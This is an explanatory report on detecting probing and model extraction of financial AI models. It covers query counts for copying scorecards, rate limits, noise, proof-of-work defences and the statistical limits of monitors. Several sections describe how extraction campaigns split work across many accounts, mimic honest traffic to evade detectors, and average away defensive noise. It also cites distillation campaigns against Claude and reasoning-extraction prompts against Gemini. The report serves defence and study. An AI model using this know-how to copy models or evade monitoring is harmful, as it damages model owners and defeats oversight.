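# Detecting when users probe financial AI models

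## What it means to probe a financial model

Banks, insurers and payment companies use artificial intelligence (AI) models to answer many of the requests they receive. A model here is a program that has learned from past data to turn an input, such as a loan application, into an output, such as an approval. In the *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, an industry survey by Cambridge Judge Business School, 74% of firms reported using or piloting AI for customer support, 58% for fraud detection and 54% for credit risk modelling. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites 2024 findings that around 75% of surveyed financial firms in Britain used AI in some form.

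Probing a financial model means sending it repeated or systematic requests (queries) to learn how it behaves, rather than to use its answers. Each answer reveals a little about the model, and someone who sends many well-chosen queries can combine this information. Price comparison sites, insurance brokers, auditors and large merchants use the same channels, and their traffic can be just as heavy and repetitive, so a firm that wants to recognise probing has to distinguish it from their queries.

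### Principals and their access

A principal is a person or organisation that a system exists to serve: a customer, a broker, a merchant, a corporate client or an employee, acting directly or through software. *SoK* (Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues, 2021), a survey of research on governing machine-learning systems, uses the word more broadly to include the end user, the model's owner and builder, the collector of its data, the regulator and the adversary. It notes that one party may hold several of these roles. A prober is often both an end user and an adversary.

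Users have good reason to access financial models. A bank that lends to the public must take applications from strangers, an insurer that sells online must quote to people who may never buy, and a card issuer must answer the payment requests that merchants send. Passwords and permissions control who gets access, but a prober has usually passed these checks already. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) includes this in its definition of the problem, describing an attacker who "uses legitimate access to systematically probe" a model. The firm must therefore judge the user's purpose, which a single query seldom reveals.

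Some probers gain access by lying. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the AI company Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of running more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Compulife Software Inc. v. Newman* (Brasher, 2024), a US federal appeals court ruling, describes a smaller case in which a man permanently barred from the insurance profession obtained a company's quoting software by falsely claiming in an email to work with one of its licensees. Better identity checks would help against both. But once a firm has accepted a false account, it still has to work out what the account holder wants the answers for, as it would with a real one.

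### What each answer gives away

A credit model typically turns an application *x* (income, debts, payment history) into a score *s(x)* and compares the score with a cut-off *t*. The lender approves if *s(x)* ≥ *t* and declines otherwise. The applications that score exactly *t* form the decision boundary, which separates approvals from refusals. Each decision shows which side of the boundary an application is on. If two applications differ only in income and get opposite results, the boundary lies between the two incomes.

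A refusal reveals more than which side of the model's cutoff an applicant falls on, because the law requires lenders to explain it. US rules, as interpreted by the consumer finance regulator, the CFPB, require creditors to disclose the principal reasons for denying an application, but don't set a fixed number. In a case reported in the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit rating. The CJEU, the EU's Court of Justice, held that the customer was entitled to an explanation good enough to understand and challenge the decision. The scoring company need not publish its algorithm but must explain the procedure and principles it applied, according to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss legal commentary on the case. A lender that suspects probing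 therefore cannot stop giving reasons.

Payment companies have more freedom to withhold their reasons. Stripe, which processes payments for merchants, explains in *Declines* that when a customer pays by card, the issuer's automated systems weigh signals such as spending habits, account balance and card details. If the payment fails, the merchant receives a code. Stripe's guide to these codes sorts them by how much the customer should learn. A customer whose card has expired, or who mistyped the security code, needs to know that to try again. But if the code means suspected fraud, or a lost or stolen card, Stripe instructs the merchant to present it as a generic decline. Someone testing the fraud model then sees one uninformative message where the merchant sees several distinct ones. A thief can still learn from the specific messages that help honest customers fix a payment, such as one saying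 the security code is wrong.

An insurance pricing model returns a price. Life insurance quotes in the Compulife case depended on the applicant's state, date of birth, sex, smoking status and health class, among other things. Anyone who changes one of these and holds the rest fixed can see how it affects the price. A price can also carry much more information than an approval or refusal, which carries at most one bit. A premium quoted to the penny between £200 and £1,200 can take about 100,000 values, or up to 16.6 bits. The practical gain is smaller, because similar customers get similar prices and a prober can guess much of the answer in advance.

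Chat assistants return text that can contain almost anything, including a fact, a house rule, the reason for a refusal or a worked calculation. Most run on a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of writing to produce more text. Google Threat Intelligence Group found one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at making Google's Gemini model print its full reasoning, which users normally see only in summary. The group also warns that a competitor could target a model tuned for financial data analysis to build a rival product, though it cites no actual case.

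### Three aims

Some users probe a model to build a working copy of it from its answers to queries, which is called model extraction. In *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) call the original the target model and the copy the substitute model, and they use "fidelity" for how closely the two match. The attacker collects pairs of inputs and outputs, trains the substitute on them, and uses the results of early rounds to choose more informative inputs for later ones.

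Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation, and the technique is legitimate in itself. AI companies distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, as Anthropic acknowledges, and Google sells distillation as a cloud service. Distillation becomes a form of extraction when the owner of the first model has not given permission. A detector can at best recognise the technique, because permission is a matter of contract and can't be seen in the queries.

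The Compulife dispute is an example of copying in insurance. Compulife sells software that compares life insurance rates, and it ran a public website where anyone could get a free quote. Brasher records that its competitors used a bot to collect between 3 million and 43.5 million quotes, then used them on their own sites while Compulife's sales fell. Proskauer's *Scraping of public data by competitor constitutes trade secret misappropriation*, a law firm's account of the ruling, stresses that the site had no user agreement at the time and that a person typing in requests by hand would almost certainly have done nothing wrong. The copying was wrongful largely because of its volume. Compulife's software looked up its rates in a database, so the case is evidence of the motive for copying and the harm it causes, but it applies to copying a learned model only by analogy.

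Other probers want to find a threshold and don't need to know the rest of the model. Suppose a bank's fraud model holds transfers above a certain amount to new payees. An account holder can narrow down that amount by sending transfers of different sizes and noting which ones the bank holds, then keep later transfers below it.

Other users look for the inputs that yield a better result. For example, a driver might request a dozen motor insurance quotes, changing the job title and yearly mileage each time, and take the cheapest. Choosing among job titles that the driver could truthfully give is ordinary shopping, but giving a false mileage is misrepresentation. The insurer's log may look the same in both cases.

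Copying can also serve the other two aims. RAND's *Model Extraction* describes stolen models as safe "training ranges", where attackers look for weaknesses before attacking the original. Once probers have a good enough copy, they can do their trial and error on their own computers, where the firm cannot observe it. The firm's main chance to detect them is therefore during the copying.

### Detectors and how to score them

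Anthropic gives a lightly altered example of a prompt from such campaigns, which asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any bank employee might send the same prompt. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times, from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) also starts from the observation that each query looks normal, since attackers often take their queries from natural text or real tasks. The evidence is how a whole batch differs from past traffic.

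A per-account detector judges each account by its own queries, checking how many it sends, how evenly they spread over the possible inputs, and whether they resemble an ordinary customer's. A cross-account detector looks for patterns across the queries of many accounts, so it may catch a prober who splits the work until each account looks unremarkable. Firms can also try to link accounts to one operator through payment, device or network data. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) studies what detection is still possible when this linking fails and the provider has only the queries.

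Two rates measure how well a detector works. The detection rate is the share of probing cases that it flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of honest accounts, or of periods without probing, that it flags. Neither means much alone, since a detector that flags everyone has a perfect detection rate. The operator sets the score above which the detector raises an alarm, and lowering this threshold generally raises both rates.

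The detection rate depends on how much honest traffic is mixed in with the probing. In tests on batches of 1,500 queries, Liu and colleagues flagged every batch that came wholly from an attacker and 0.3% of the honest ones. When the attacker's queries made up only 5% of a batch, they flagged 59% of the batches. A false-alarm rate also has to be stated with its unit, because 1% of weeks is a very different burden from 1% of accounts. Khilar aims for false alarms in at most 1% of weeks, or about one every two years. If a bank has a million customers, of whom 100 are probing, a detector that flags 90% of probers and 1% of honest customers will flag 90 probers and 9,999 honest customers. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged accounts would then belong to a prober.

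Those false alarms would fall mostly on honest users whose routine behaviour resembles probing. A comparison shopper asks many insurers for a price and changes the excess to see how the price changes. A broker does this all day for different clients. A corporate client's software sends the same template hundreds of times, and a merchant retries failed payments in bulk. Brasher notes that automated collection can be legitimate, citing uses such as price aggregation, budgeting apps, academic research and journalism.

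Auditors come closest to attackers, because their job is to learn how a model behaves. They are *probing* in the plain sense of the word, but with a mandate or a public purpose that an attacker lacks. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) examines whether a fairness auditor, who compares a model's answers across groups of people, could end up extracting the model. Its main result on this question is that finding a small set of comparisons that would pin down the model is NP-complete, meaning that no efficient general method is known. This gives model owners some reassurance, although a problem that is hard in general can still be easy in a particular case.

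Honest users who behave alike are a problem for cross-account detectors in particular. Khilar gives the examples of students working towards the same deadline and company scripts that send templated prompts from several accounts, and reports that a customer who benchmarks a model from ten accounts looks like a distiller.

### Kinds of evidence

The conclusions people can draw about probing depend a good deal on how they study it. Mathematical results apply to every detector that meets their assumptions, including ones that nobody has built yet. They can establish that two kinds of traffic are impossible to tell apart under given conditions, but measurement is needed to find out how often those conditions hold at a bank or an insurer.

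In a laboratory experiment, researchers know which queries are attacks because they planted them, so they can calculate both error rates. The weakness of these experiments is that they can be unrealistic. For example, Khilar used logs of consumer chats, treated each scrambled internet address as one account, and worked with groups in which the attacker held 14% to 50% of the accounts. Fifty attacking accounts among 100,000 customers would be 0.05%, as Khilar also points out.

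Reports from live systems show that probing happens and how large it can get, but a company can count only the campaigns it noticed, so its report can't be used to calculate a detection rate. Companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic used its report on the 24,000 accounts to argue for export controls on advanced chips, a policy it already supported. The report may still be accurate, but outsiders have to take its attribution to particular laboratories largely on trust.

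In court cases and other disputes, someone has a reason to contest the facts. Even so, the court in Compulife could not establish what share of the database the competitors had taken, and a single lawsuit can't show how common such copying is. Rules and audits describe legitimate conduct, including what a lender must disclose, who may test a model, and what systematic testing looks like, but a rule is weak evidence of what firms actually do.

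Much of the best measurement comes from outside finance, especially from services that sell access to language models. The finding that a pattern of queries can reveal what a single query hides should also apply to banks and insurers, but the percentages may not. A loan application is a set of fixed fields about a named person, whereas a chat prompt is free text from an account that may not be tied to a verified name. A detector that compares the topics of prompts has little to compare when the inputs are incomes and postcodes.

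## How many queries it takes to map a model, and what a rate limit buys

A query cap protects a model only if a prober needs more answers than the cap allows. A prober may need only a few answers to map a simple model, and the number depends heavily on how much information each answer contains.

### A cutoff and a scorecard

Suppose a lender declines everyone whose income is below a cutoff somewhere between £0 and £64,000, and a prober wants to find the cutoff to within £1,000. Trying every thousand in turn could take 63 applications, but testing the middle of the remaining range each time takes only six. If the cutoff is £41,500, the lender declines an application with an income of £32,000, so the cutoff must be higher. It approves one with £48,000, which leaves the range from £32,000 to £48,000. Four more applications, at £40,000, £44,000, £42,000 and £41,000, narrow the range to between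 £41,000 and £42,000. Each answer halves the range, and since 2⁶ = 64, six answers are enough to identify one of the 64 bands.

The method works only if the lender answers consistently and the prober can change the income while holding everything else fixed. Under those conditions, the prober could find the cutoff to within a pound with ten more answers, 16 in all.

A scorecard combines many inputs. With 20 of them, the score is

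*s* = *a*₀ + *a*₁*x*₁ + … + *a*₂₀*x*₂₀,

where each *x* is a fact about the applicant and each *a* is a fixed number that the lender keeps secret. If the lender returns the raw score, every answer gives the prober one equation in the 21 secret numbers, and 21 independent equations are enough to solve for all of them. The prober could send one baseline application, then 20 more that each change a single input, and work out each weight from the change in the score. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, give the general rule that a linear model with *d* inputs takes *d* + 1 answers. The rule also covers logistic regression, a common method in credit scoring that converts the sum into a probability, because the prober can convert the probability back.

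Real scorecards often award points for bands, such as two to five years at the same address, and each band adds an unknown. With 20 inputs of five bands each, the count rises to 81, which is still small but can't fall much further. *Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries* (2026) proves that even plain linear regression needs a number of answers proportional to the number of inputs.

A few answers are enough because one formula calculates every applicant's score from the same weights. In a table of prices with no formula behind it, one entry reveals little about the next, which may help explain why the bot in the Compulife case collected millions of quotes.

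### Why richer answers cut the count

A lender that returns only "approve" or "decline" makes its scorecard harder to copy, because the prober has to search for the decision boundary from many directions instead of solving equations. Chandrasekaran and colleagues ran such a search against a linear classifier with 64 inputs, trained on images of handwritten digits. They needed 900 yes-or-no answers to make a very close copy, whereas 65 raw scores would have given an exact one. The 900 answers would still have cost only nine US cents at the price Amazon then charged for predictions.

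*HE-OFT* (Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü, 2026) found a wider gap between returning scores and returning only the winning class. The paper presents a way for several organisations to train a model together while keeping it encrypted, and measures how easily a member could copy the shared part. That part is a linear layer, which classifies a text from 768 numbers describing it. When the system returned its scores, 769 answers were enough to recover the layer exactly. When it returned only the winning class, a copy that agreed with the original 90% of the time took about 12,000 answers for news stories in four classes, and about 200,000 for bank customers' messages in 77 classes.

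The label-only copies therefore took 16 to 260 times as many answers and were still worse. An attacker could need fewer answers than these figures suggest, because the simulated attacker mostly sent random queries. Kanpak and colleagues point out that known methods for locating each boundary directly would scale better when the attacker wants high precision. They also fitted a rule of thumb to their results, in which the attacker needs about 0.4*Cd*/*ε* answers, where *C* is the number of classes, *d* the number of inputs and *ε* the share of disagreements the attacker will tolerate. By this rule, copying a yes-or-no credit decision on 20 inputs with 90% agreement would take about 160 answers. This estimate is rough because the rule was fitted to much larger text models.

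A counterfactual explanation, which describes the smallest change to an application that would reverse the decision, can reveal even more than a score. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that one such explanation can reveal a linear model's entire decision boundary. The shortest straight line from an applicant to the boundary meets it at a right angle, so the explanation reveals where the boundary lies and how it tilts. If the lender instead measures a change by adding up the changes to each input, the prober needs one more explanation than there are inputs, or 21 for the toy scorecard.

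Otto and colleagues note that banking rules favour linear models because they are easy to explain, so the result is relevant to models that banks use. But it assumes exact explanations and inputs that can take any value. An approximate explanation, such as telling customers they need "about £3,000 more income", reveals less. The reasons that US lenders must give for a refusal reveal even less, since a reason such as "income too low" doesn't include the size of the shortfall.

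### Extraction as active learning

In active learning, the learner chooses which examples to ask about, and usually needs far fewer than in ordinary machine learning, where it takes examples as they come. A prober who could only watch random applicants would need on the order of 64 of them to locate the income cutoff within a £1,000 band, and roughly twice as many each time the band halved. A prober who chooses the incomes needs only one more answer for each halving.

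Chandrasekaran and colleagues treat extraction as active learning in which the model's owner supplies the labels. Under this framing, any learning method that composes its own queries can also extract a model with the same number of queries, so progress in active learning also helps people who want to copy models. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) similarly describes extraction as finding an identical model with the fewest queries in the worst case.

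How freely the prober can choose inputs also matters. *Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries* proves, for a class of models closely related to linear regression, that a learner who picks from a fixed pool of examples can't match one who invents them. Insurance quote forms often accept an invented driver, but a loan application usually has to name a person whose records the lender can check, which limits the prober to the identities available.

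*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) separates these two constraints for language models. An attacker has a query budget, which is the total number of requests they can make, and a data budget, which is the number of distinct inputs they have available to send. Rate limits restrict the query budget. In lending, identity checks would restrict the data budget. A prober with plenty of queries but only three usable identities may still learn little about applicants unlike those three.

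Being able to invent inputs also helps only if the prober knows what to invent. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Kaleem and colleagues, 2022) compared attacks on image classifiers. An attack that used images of the right kind took fewer than 10,000 queries, while one that generated its images from scratch took 2 million to 20 million. Someone who works in lending knows what a plausible applicant looks like, so they start with much of this advantage.

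Answers to ordinary queries can together reveal a model's decision rules. If a linear model approves two applicants, it must also approve anyone whose details lie on the straight line between them. Otto and colleagues extend this reasoning to find every decision that a given set of answers determines. A broker with years of ordinary quotes may therefore know a good deal about an insurer's acceptance rules without ever probing the model.

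### How a rate limit works

A rate limit caps how many queries an account, device, card or other unit may send in a given time. When a request arrives, the system identifies the unit it belongs to and looks up that unit's recent count. If the count is below the cap, the system answers the request and adds one to the count. Otherwise it refuses or delays the request.

The simplest rate limit uses a fixed window. An insurer might allow ten quotes a day and reset the count at midnight. This is easy to run, but a user can make 20 requests within minutes by sending ten just before midnight and ten just after. A sliding window prevents this by counting the requests in the past 24 hours, but it has to store the time of each one.

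A token bucket handles bursts differently. Each user has a bucket that holds up to *b* tokens and gains *r* new ones per day until it is full. Each request uses one token, and a user with an empty bucket must wait for the next token. Over *t* days a user can send at most *b* + *rt* requests. With *b* = 10 and *r* = 10, a customer who has been away can ask for ten quotes at once, then one every 2.4 hours. This suits people who compare several options in one sitting and then leave.

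The unit a rate limit applies to matters at least as much as the number of queries it allows. A limit per account doesn't penalize people who share an office network, but anyone who can open a second account gets a second allowance. A limit per device catches one person using several accounts on the same phone, but may also catch a family sharing a tablet. Payment sites can limit attempts per card, which works even when each attempt comes from a new account. A cap on the whole service applies no matter how many accounts a prober has, but it has to be high enough for all the honest customers combined. A patient prober can easily stay under it, and an impatient one can use up the allowance and lock everyone else out.

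### What ten queries a day does

Recovering the encrypted layer took 769 raw-score answers. With a cap of ten queries a day per account, a prober would need 77 days to collect them from one account, but could do it in one day with 77 accounts. In general, *N* queries take *N*/(*kc*) days, rounded up, where *k* is the number of accounts and *c* is the daily cap per account.

| Task | Answers | One account | 77 accounts |
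|---|---|---|---|
| Income cutoff to £1,000, yes or no | 6 | 1 day | 1 day |
| Scorecard with 20 inputs, raw score | 21 | 3 days | 1 day |
| Layer with 768 inputs, raw scores | 769 | 77 days | 1 day |
| Classifier with 64 inputs, yes or no | 900 | 90 days | 2 days |
| Layer with 768 inputs, 4 classes, label only, 90% copy | 12,000 | 3.3 years | 16 days |
| Layer with 768 inputs, 77 classes, label only, 90% copy | 200,000 | 55 years | 260 days |

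A cap of ten queries a day does not protect the income cutoff. Lowering the cap to one a day would stretch the search to six days, but it would also stop an honest applicant from correcting a typing error the same day. The cap is much more useful against the larger tasks, especially if the model changes before they are finished. If a lender replaced its model every quarter, a 77-day project would finish at about the time the model was retired.

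How well a rate limit works against a prober with many accounts depends on how hard each extra account is to get. Seventy-seven bank accounts in verified names are much harder to get than 77 email addresses for a quote site. Spreading the queries also makes each account look ordinary, as Khilar observes, so a per-account limit can slow only the probers who don't try to hide. Honest brokers, who have no reason to hide, will also hit the limit often unless the firm registers them for a higher one.

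Kanpak and colleagues set their query limit on the assumption that nine organisations in a group of ten might combine their answers. To keep the nine from making a 90% copy, they allow each organisation only about 1,300 queries for the four-class model, compared with about 22,000 for the 77-class one. The four-class model needs the tighter limit because it is easier to copy. This is a problem for lenders whose models give only two answers, because those models would probably need tight limits too.

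### Coarser answers, noise and delay

A firm can also make each answer less useful to an attacker. The strongest common way is to return a decision instead of a score, and the figures above show how much this can raise the number of queries needed. Rounding the score is a milder step that removes the small differences some attacks rely on, but *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) reports that attackers overcame this by comparing inputs that are further apart. Insurers can do little of either, because customers need to know the exact premium.

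Another option is to give some wrong answers at random. Chandrasekaran and colleagues show why this is weak. The prober can repeat a question and take the most common reply, provided the errors are independent and less than half of the replies are wrong. If a task takes *q* queries without errors, this method takes at most

8*q* ln(*q*/*δ*) / (1 − 2*ρ*)²,

where *ρ* is the chance of a wrong answer and *δ* sets the risk of failure that the prober accepts. The factor 8/(1 − 2*ρ*)² is 12.5 when 10% of answers are wrong and 200 when 40% are. A better method did much better than this bound in practice. With 40% of answers wrong, the 64-input classifier took 36,546 queries to copy, about 40 times the original 900. At ten a day, that would still turn three months into ten years.

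Adding noise to a model's answers also gives honest customers wrong answers. When Kanpak and colleagues added enough noise to their four-class model to hold a copy to 77% agreement, the model's own accuracy fell to 37%, which is worse than always guessing the most common class. They prefer to limit queries, because noise harms every answer equally while a cap mainly affects people who ask a lot. A lender that used noise would also have to explain why it approved one of two identical applicants and refused the other.

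Firms could add noise only to the scores of accounts that a detector has flagged. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, do this with random noise to slow those accounts without blocking them. In one test on images, they set the noise so that a flagged account's answers kept 75% of their normal accuracy. A copy trained on those answers got 50.0% of test images right, compared with 60.5% without noise. A prober can reduce the noise by repeating a query and averaging the scores, since averaging *M* noisy scores for the same input divides the variance of the noise by *M*. Sending every query 16 times brought the copy's accuracy back to 60.4%.

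Wang and colleagues then fixed the noise for each input, so that repeating a query returned the same distorted score. After 16 repeats the copy was still at 50.3%. The prober would now need many slightly different versions of each input to average the noise away. For a loan application, that could be as easy as adding a pound to the income, so this defence would probably be weaker for credit models than for image models. Wang and colleagues recommend combining it with rate limits, which restrict the number of repeats. Their proof covers only recovering the scores for a single input, and they leave open the minimum number of queries needed to copy a whole model.

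The detector can also flag a customer by mistake, and that customer would get worse answers and might not know it. Wang and colleagues say that some users would need a way to appeal, and that firms should check whether the detector flags some groups more than others.

Tests of such defences can also overstate how well they work. Libon and colleagues examined a defence that distorts a language model's text to make it less useful for training, and found that its original evaluation was based on an attacker who asked each question once and trained on the unedited answers. Deleting repetitive passages from the answers produced a significantly better copy of the model without any extra queries.

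Delay makes users wait for answers without changing them. It works best against a search in which each question depends on the last answer. If a lender takes a day to decide, a six-step halving search takes six days, however many accounts the prober has. The prober could instead try all 63 whole-thousand incomes at once and finish in a day, but would need over ten times as many applications. Delay does little harm where customers already expect to wait, as with a mortgage, but is impractical for a card payment at a till.

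### Charging for information

Rate limits count every query equally, although some reveal much more than others. Dziedzic and colleagues designed a system that aims to require more computing for queries that reveal more. Before users can read an answer, their computer must solve a puzzle called a proof of work. It has to find a string of characters that, when combined with the server's challenge and put through a scrambling function, gives a result starting with *k* zeros. This takes about 2*ᵏ* attempts on average, while the server can check the solution in one.

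To set *k*, the owner trains 50 or 250 separate models on parts of the original data and lets them vote on each query. An answer reveals more about the data when the models disagree, so the system adds more to the user's running total. It then compares that total with what an ordinary user would have reached after the same number of queries. The time needed to solve the puzzle grows exponentially with the excess.

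Dziedzic and colleagues tested this on four sets of images in 2022, simulating ordinary users with random images of the expected kind. On the three sets in their main results, these users waited 3% to 23% longer for answers. Attackers who sent unrelated images waited 40 to 289 times as long. On handwritten digits, the time for 10,000 queries rose from 74 seconds to nearly six hours. But attackers who sent realistic images waited 3% to 24% longer, about the same as ordinary users, and made the most accurate copies, at 92% to 99.5%.

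That exception is serious in finance, because an experienced prober can write realistic applications. Legitimate users could also be given harder puzzles. The voting models would probably disagree about applicants with unusual histories, such as recent immigrants with short credit files, so a broker who specialised in such clients would face harder puzzles than one who didn't.

Opening many accounts might also defeat the running total. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest setting the required computation for each query separately in that case, but they did not test this, and no later study seems to have done so. They also describe a variant that makes the user's processor wait for a time that depends on what the user asks, and prove that it waited. This saves energy but needs special hardware.

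## When probing cannot be told from heavy use

A firm that wants to slow down probers without slowing everyone else has to know which accounts are probing. A better detector would correct some of the firm's mistakes, but no detector would correct them all, because probers are rare and some honest customers send the same queries as probers.

### Rare probers, many false alarms

As with the bank described earlier, an insurer with 100 probers among a million accounts would find that fewer than one flag in 100 is right if its detector flags 1% of honest accounts. In general, the share of flags that are right is

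*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*),

where *b* is the share of accounts that are probing, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. The table keeps the 100 probers, sets the detection rate at 95% and changes only *f*.

| False-alarm rate | Honest accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 90% |

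Suppose 100 of a million accounts belong to probers. About half of a detector's flags are right when its false-alarm rate is as low as the share of probers, which here is 0.01%. Catching more probers hardly helps if the false-alarm rate is much higher. A detector that caught all 100 but also flagged 1% of honest accounts would raise about 10,000 false alarms, so about 99% of its flags would be wrong. The period over which the rate is measured also matters, because flagging 0.01% of honest accounts every week produces about 5,200 false alarms a year.

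Overlooking this arithmetic is known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies the arithmetic to a small computer network that logs a million records and suffers two break-ins a day, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every affected record would need a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. The paper also cites studies of power station, mill and ship operators, which suggest that most stop trusting a device by the time half its alarms are false. On that evidence, even a false-alarm rate of 0.01% might be too high for the insurer's staff.

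*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alarm is costly, while ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies. A simple form of waiting is to act only after a second alarm. If the errors were independent, this would cut the insurer's 9,999 false flags to about 100 and still catch 90 of the probers. But a broker who sets off the detector in March will probably do so again in April, because the work is the same. A second alarm is stronger evidence of probing if it is based on different information, such as a payment card shared by several accounts.

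The share of alarms that are correct also rises if the firm judges a whole week of traffic at once. Suppose a probing campaign runs in one week out of ten, and a detector catches 90% of those weeks and raises false alarms in 1% of the others. Over 1,000 weeks it would raise 90 correct alarms and nine false ones. But keeping the false alarm rate to 1% is hard when honest users also act in groups.

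### Honest groups that look like a campaign

Each week, the monitor in Khilar's study scores groups of accounts by how distinctive their combined queries are, and raises an alarm if the highest score passes a threshold. To limit false alarms to a share *α* of weeks, the provider must set the threshold at a level that the most distinctive honest group exceeds in only that share of weeks. Khilar calls this level the benign-coordination barrier, and the monitor catches only campaigns that score above it. The barrier depends only on honest traffic, so the provider can measure it before seeing an attack.

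Sometimes an honest group behaves exactly as a campaign would. If such a group appears in a share *π* of weeks, Khilar proves that no detector can catch the campaign more often than

*α* / *π*.

If a firm allows false alarms in 1% of weeks, and an honest group whose use looks just like a probing campaign is active in 20% of weeks, the firm can detect at most 5% of campaigns. Take 100 weeks without a campaign, 20 of which contain the lookalike group. The detector may raise only one false alarm, so it can flag at most one of those 20 weeks. A week with a campaign looks the same to the detector, so it too has at most a one in 20 chance of being flagged. To catch 90% of campaigns, the firm would have to accept false alarms in 18% of weeks, or about nine a year. If lookalike groups appear in 1% of weeks or fewer, this argument doesn't limit the detection rate.

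"Exactly" is a strong condition because it requires the two groups' queries to follow the same probability distribution, including how the accounts relate to one another, and to be independent of the rest of the week's traffic. Khilar suggests that a campaign might meet this condition by forwarding real users' requests, but does not test this. A financial equivalent would be a website that passes its visitors' quote requests to an insurer and keeps a copy of every price. The requests would come from real shoppers, so their content could not reveal the copying.

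Honest groups make detection harder even when none of them matches the campaign. If *ν* such groups appear in an average week and their scores are independent, a campaign must score higher than all but a fraction of about *α*/*ν* of them, where *α* is the false-alarm rate. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it must score higher than 199 in 200 honest groups if two appear a week, and 1,999 in 2,000 if 20 do. Khilar's own data contradicted the independence assumption, because the threshold for one of the main detectors stayed flat as the number of accounts grew. The formula therefore suggests that detection gets harder with more honest groups, but it is a poor basis for setting a threshold.

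If the campaign differs even slightly from honest traffic, a patient monitor can add up the evidence. Let *D* be the average evidence that one week of a campaign provides. Formally, it is the relative entropy between the distributions of weekly scores with and without a campaign, which is zero when they are identical. The best possible test then needs about

ln(1/*α*) / *D*

weeks on average. Here *α* is the chance that the whole test ends in a false alarm, rather than the share of weeks with one. At 1%, the top of the fraction is 4.6, so a campaign with *D* = 0.5 takes about nine weeks to detect and one with *D* = 0.05 takes 92. Imitating honest users therefore delays detection without preventing it, as long as some difference remains and the campaign continues. A practical version of the test also needs a minimum time. With the 320 past periods that Khilar used for comparison, one week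 can contribute at most 2.24 units of evidence, so even an obvious campaign takes three weeks.

Many attempts to map a credit model would be over by then, since a user sending ten queries a day can copy a 20-input scorecard in three days if it returns raw scores.

Khilar's fourth result concerns how many useful queries a campaign can hide. Suppose a share *p* of honest queries falls in the region that interests the attacker. The campaign that is hardest to detect has the same mix as honest traffic, except that a slightly larger share *c* falls in that region. Each query then provides evidence of

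*c* ln(*c*/*p*) + (1 − *c*) ln((1 − *c*)/(1 − *p*)),

which is roughly (*c* − *p*)²/(2*p*(1 − *p*)) when *c* is close to *p*. Over *n* queries, the attacker sends *m* = *n*(*c* − *p*) more useful queries than honest users would. Keeping the total evidence below ln(1/*α*) limits this excess to about

*m* = √(2*p*(1 − *p*)*n* ln(1/*α*)).

In Khilar's chat data, 1.48% of honest queries were in the useful region. A campaign of 1,640 queries a week sends 19,680 in twelve weeks. If its mix of queries matched honest traffic, about 291 of these would be useful. The formula allows about 51 more, which is three times the standard deviation expected by chance in honest traffic (about 17). Four times as much traffic would hide only twice as many extra queries.

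This figure assumes that the monitor already knows which accounts to watch. When it doesn't, an attacker can pose as a type of user who sends useful queries all the time. If a share *q* of *A* accounts are of that type, then over *w* weeks the number of posing accounts that can stay hidden is about

√(2*Aq* ln(1/*α*) / (*w*(1 − *q*))).

For 100,000 accounts, twelve weeks and the 0.25% share of heavy users that Khilar measured, the formula gives 14 accounts. An insurer would probably have a larger share of brokers and other heavy users. At 5%, the formula gives about 64 accounts, each of which could send useful queries all day. Registering brokers and checking their identities would make it much harder to pose as one.

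The square-root limit helps most when useful queries are rare, as they are for someone trying to copy one narrow skill of a chatbot. But almost any ordinary loan application reveals something about a linear scorecard, so the useful share *p* is close to 100% and the prober has little reason to send unusual queries.

### Similar queries from different people

Some detectors compare individual queries instead of groups of accounts. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) studies detectors that store recent queries and flag a new one if it is too close to an old one. The paper covers image classifiers, which attackers try to fool by submitting many slightly altered copies of a picture. Allowing a larger distance between matching queries catches more of these copies but also flags more unrelated pictures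 that happen to look alike.

Their simplest model has a detector that rounds each input to the nearest whole unit and flags two inputs that round to the same value. Each honest input clusters around a whole number of its own, which favours the defender. The attacker changes an input by a random step with standard deviation *β*. When there is only one input, the detection rate *d* and the false-alarm rate *f* must satisfy

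*d* ≤ 1 − 2(1 − Φ(1/(2*β*)))(1 − *f*),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*. Imagine an insurer that rounds yearly mileage to the nearest thousand and keeps false alarms at 1%. If a prober's steps have a standard deviation of 250 miles, the insurer can catch at most 95% of them. The ceiling falls to 69% for steps of 500 miles and 39% for steps of 1,000.

A more general theorem covers any detector that roughly preserves distances, so that similar inputs look similar to it. The ceiling then depends on how the prober's steps compare with *M*, the average distance between two honest queries:

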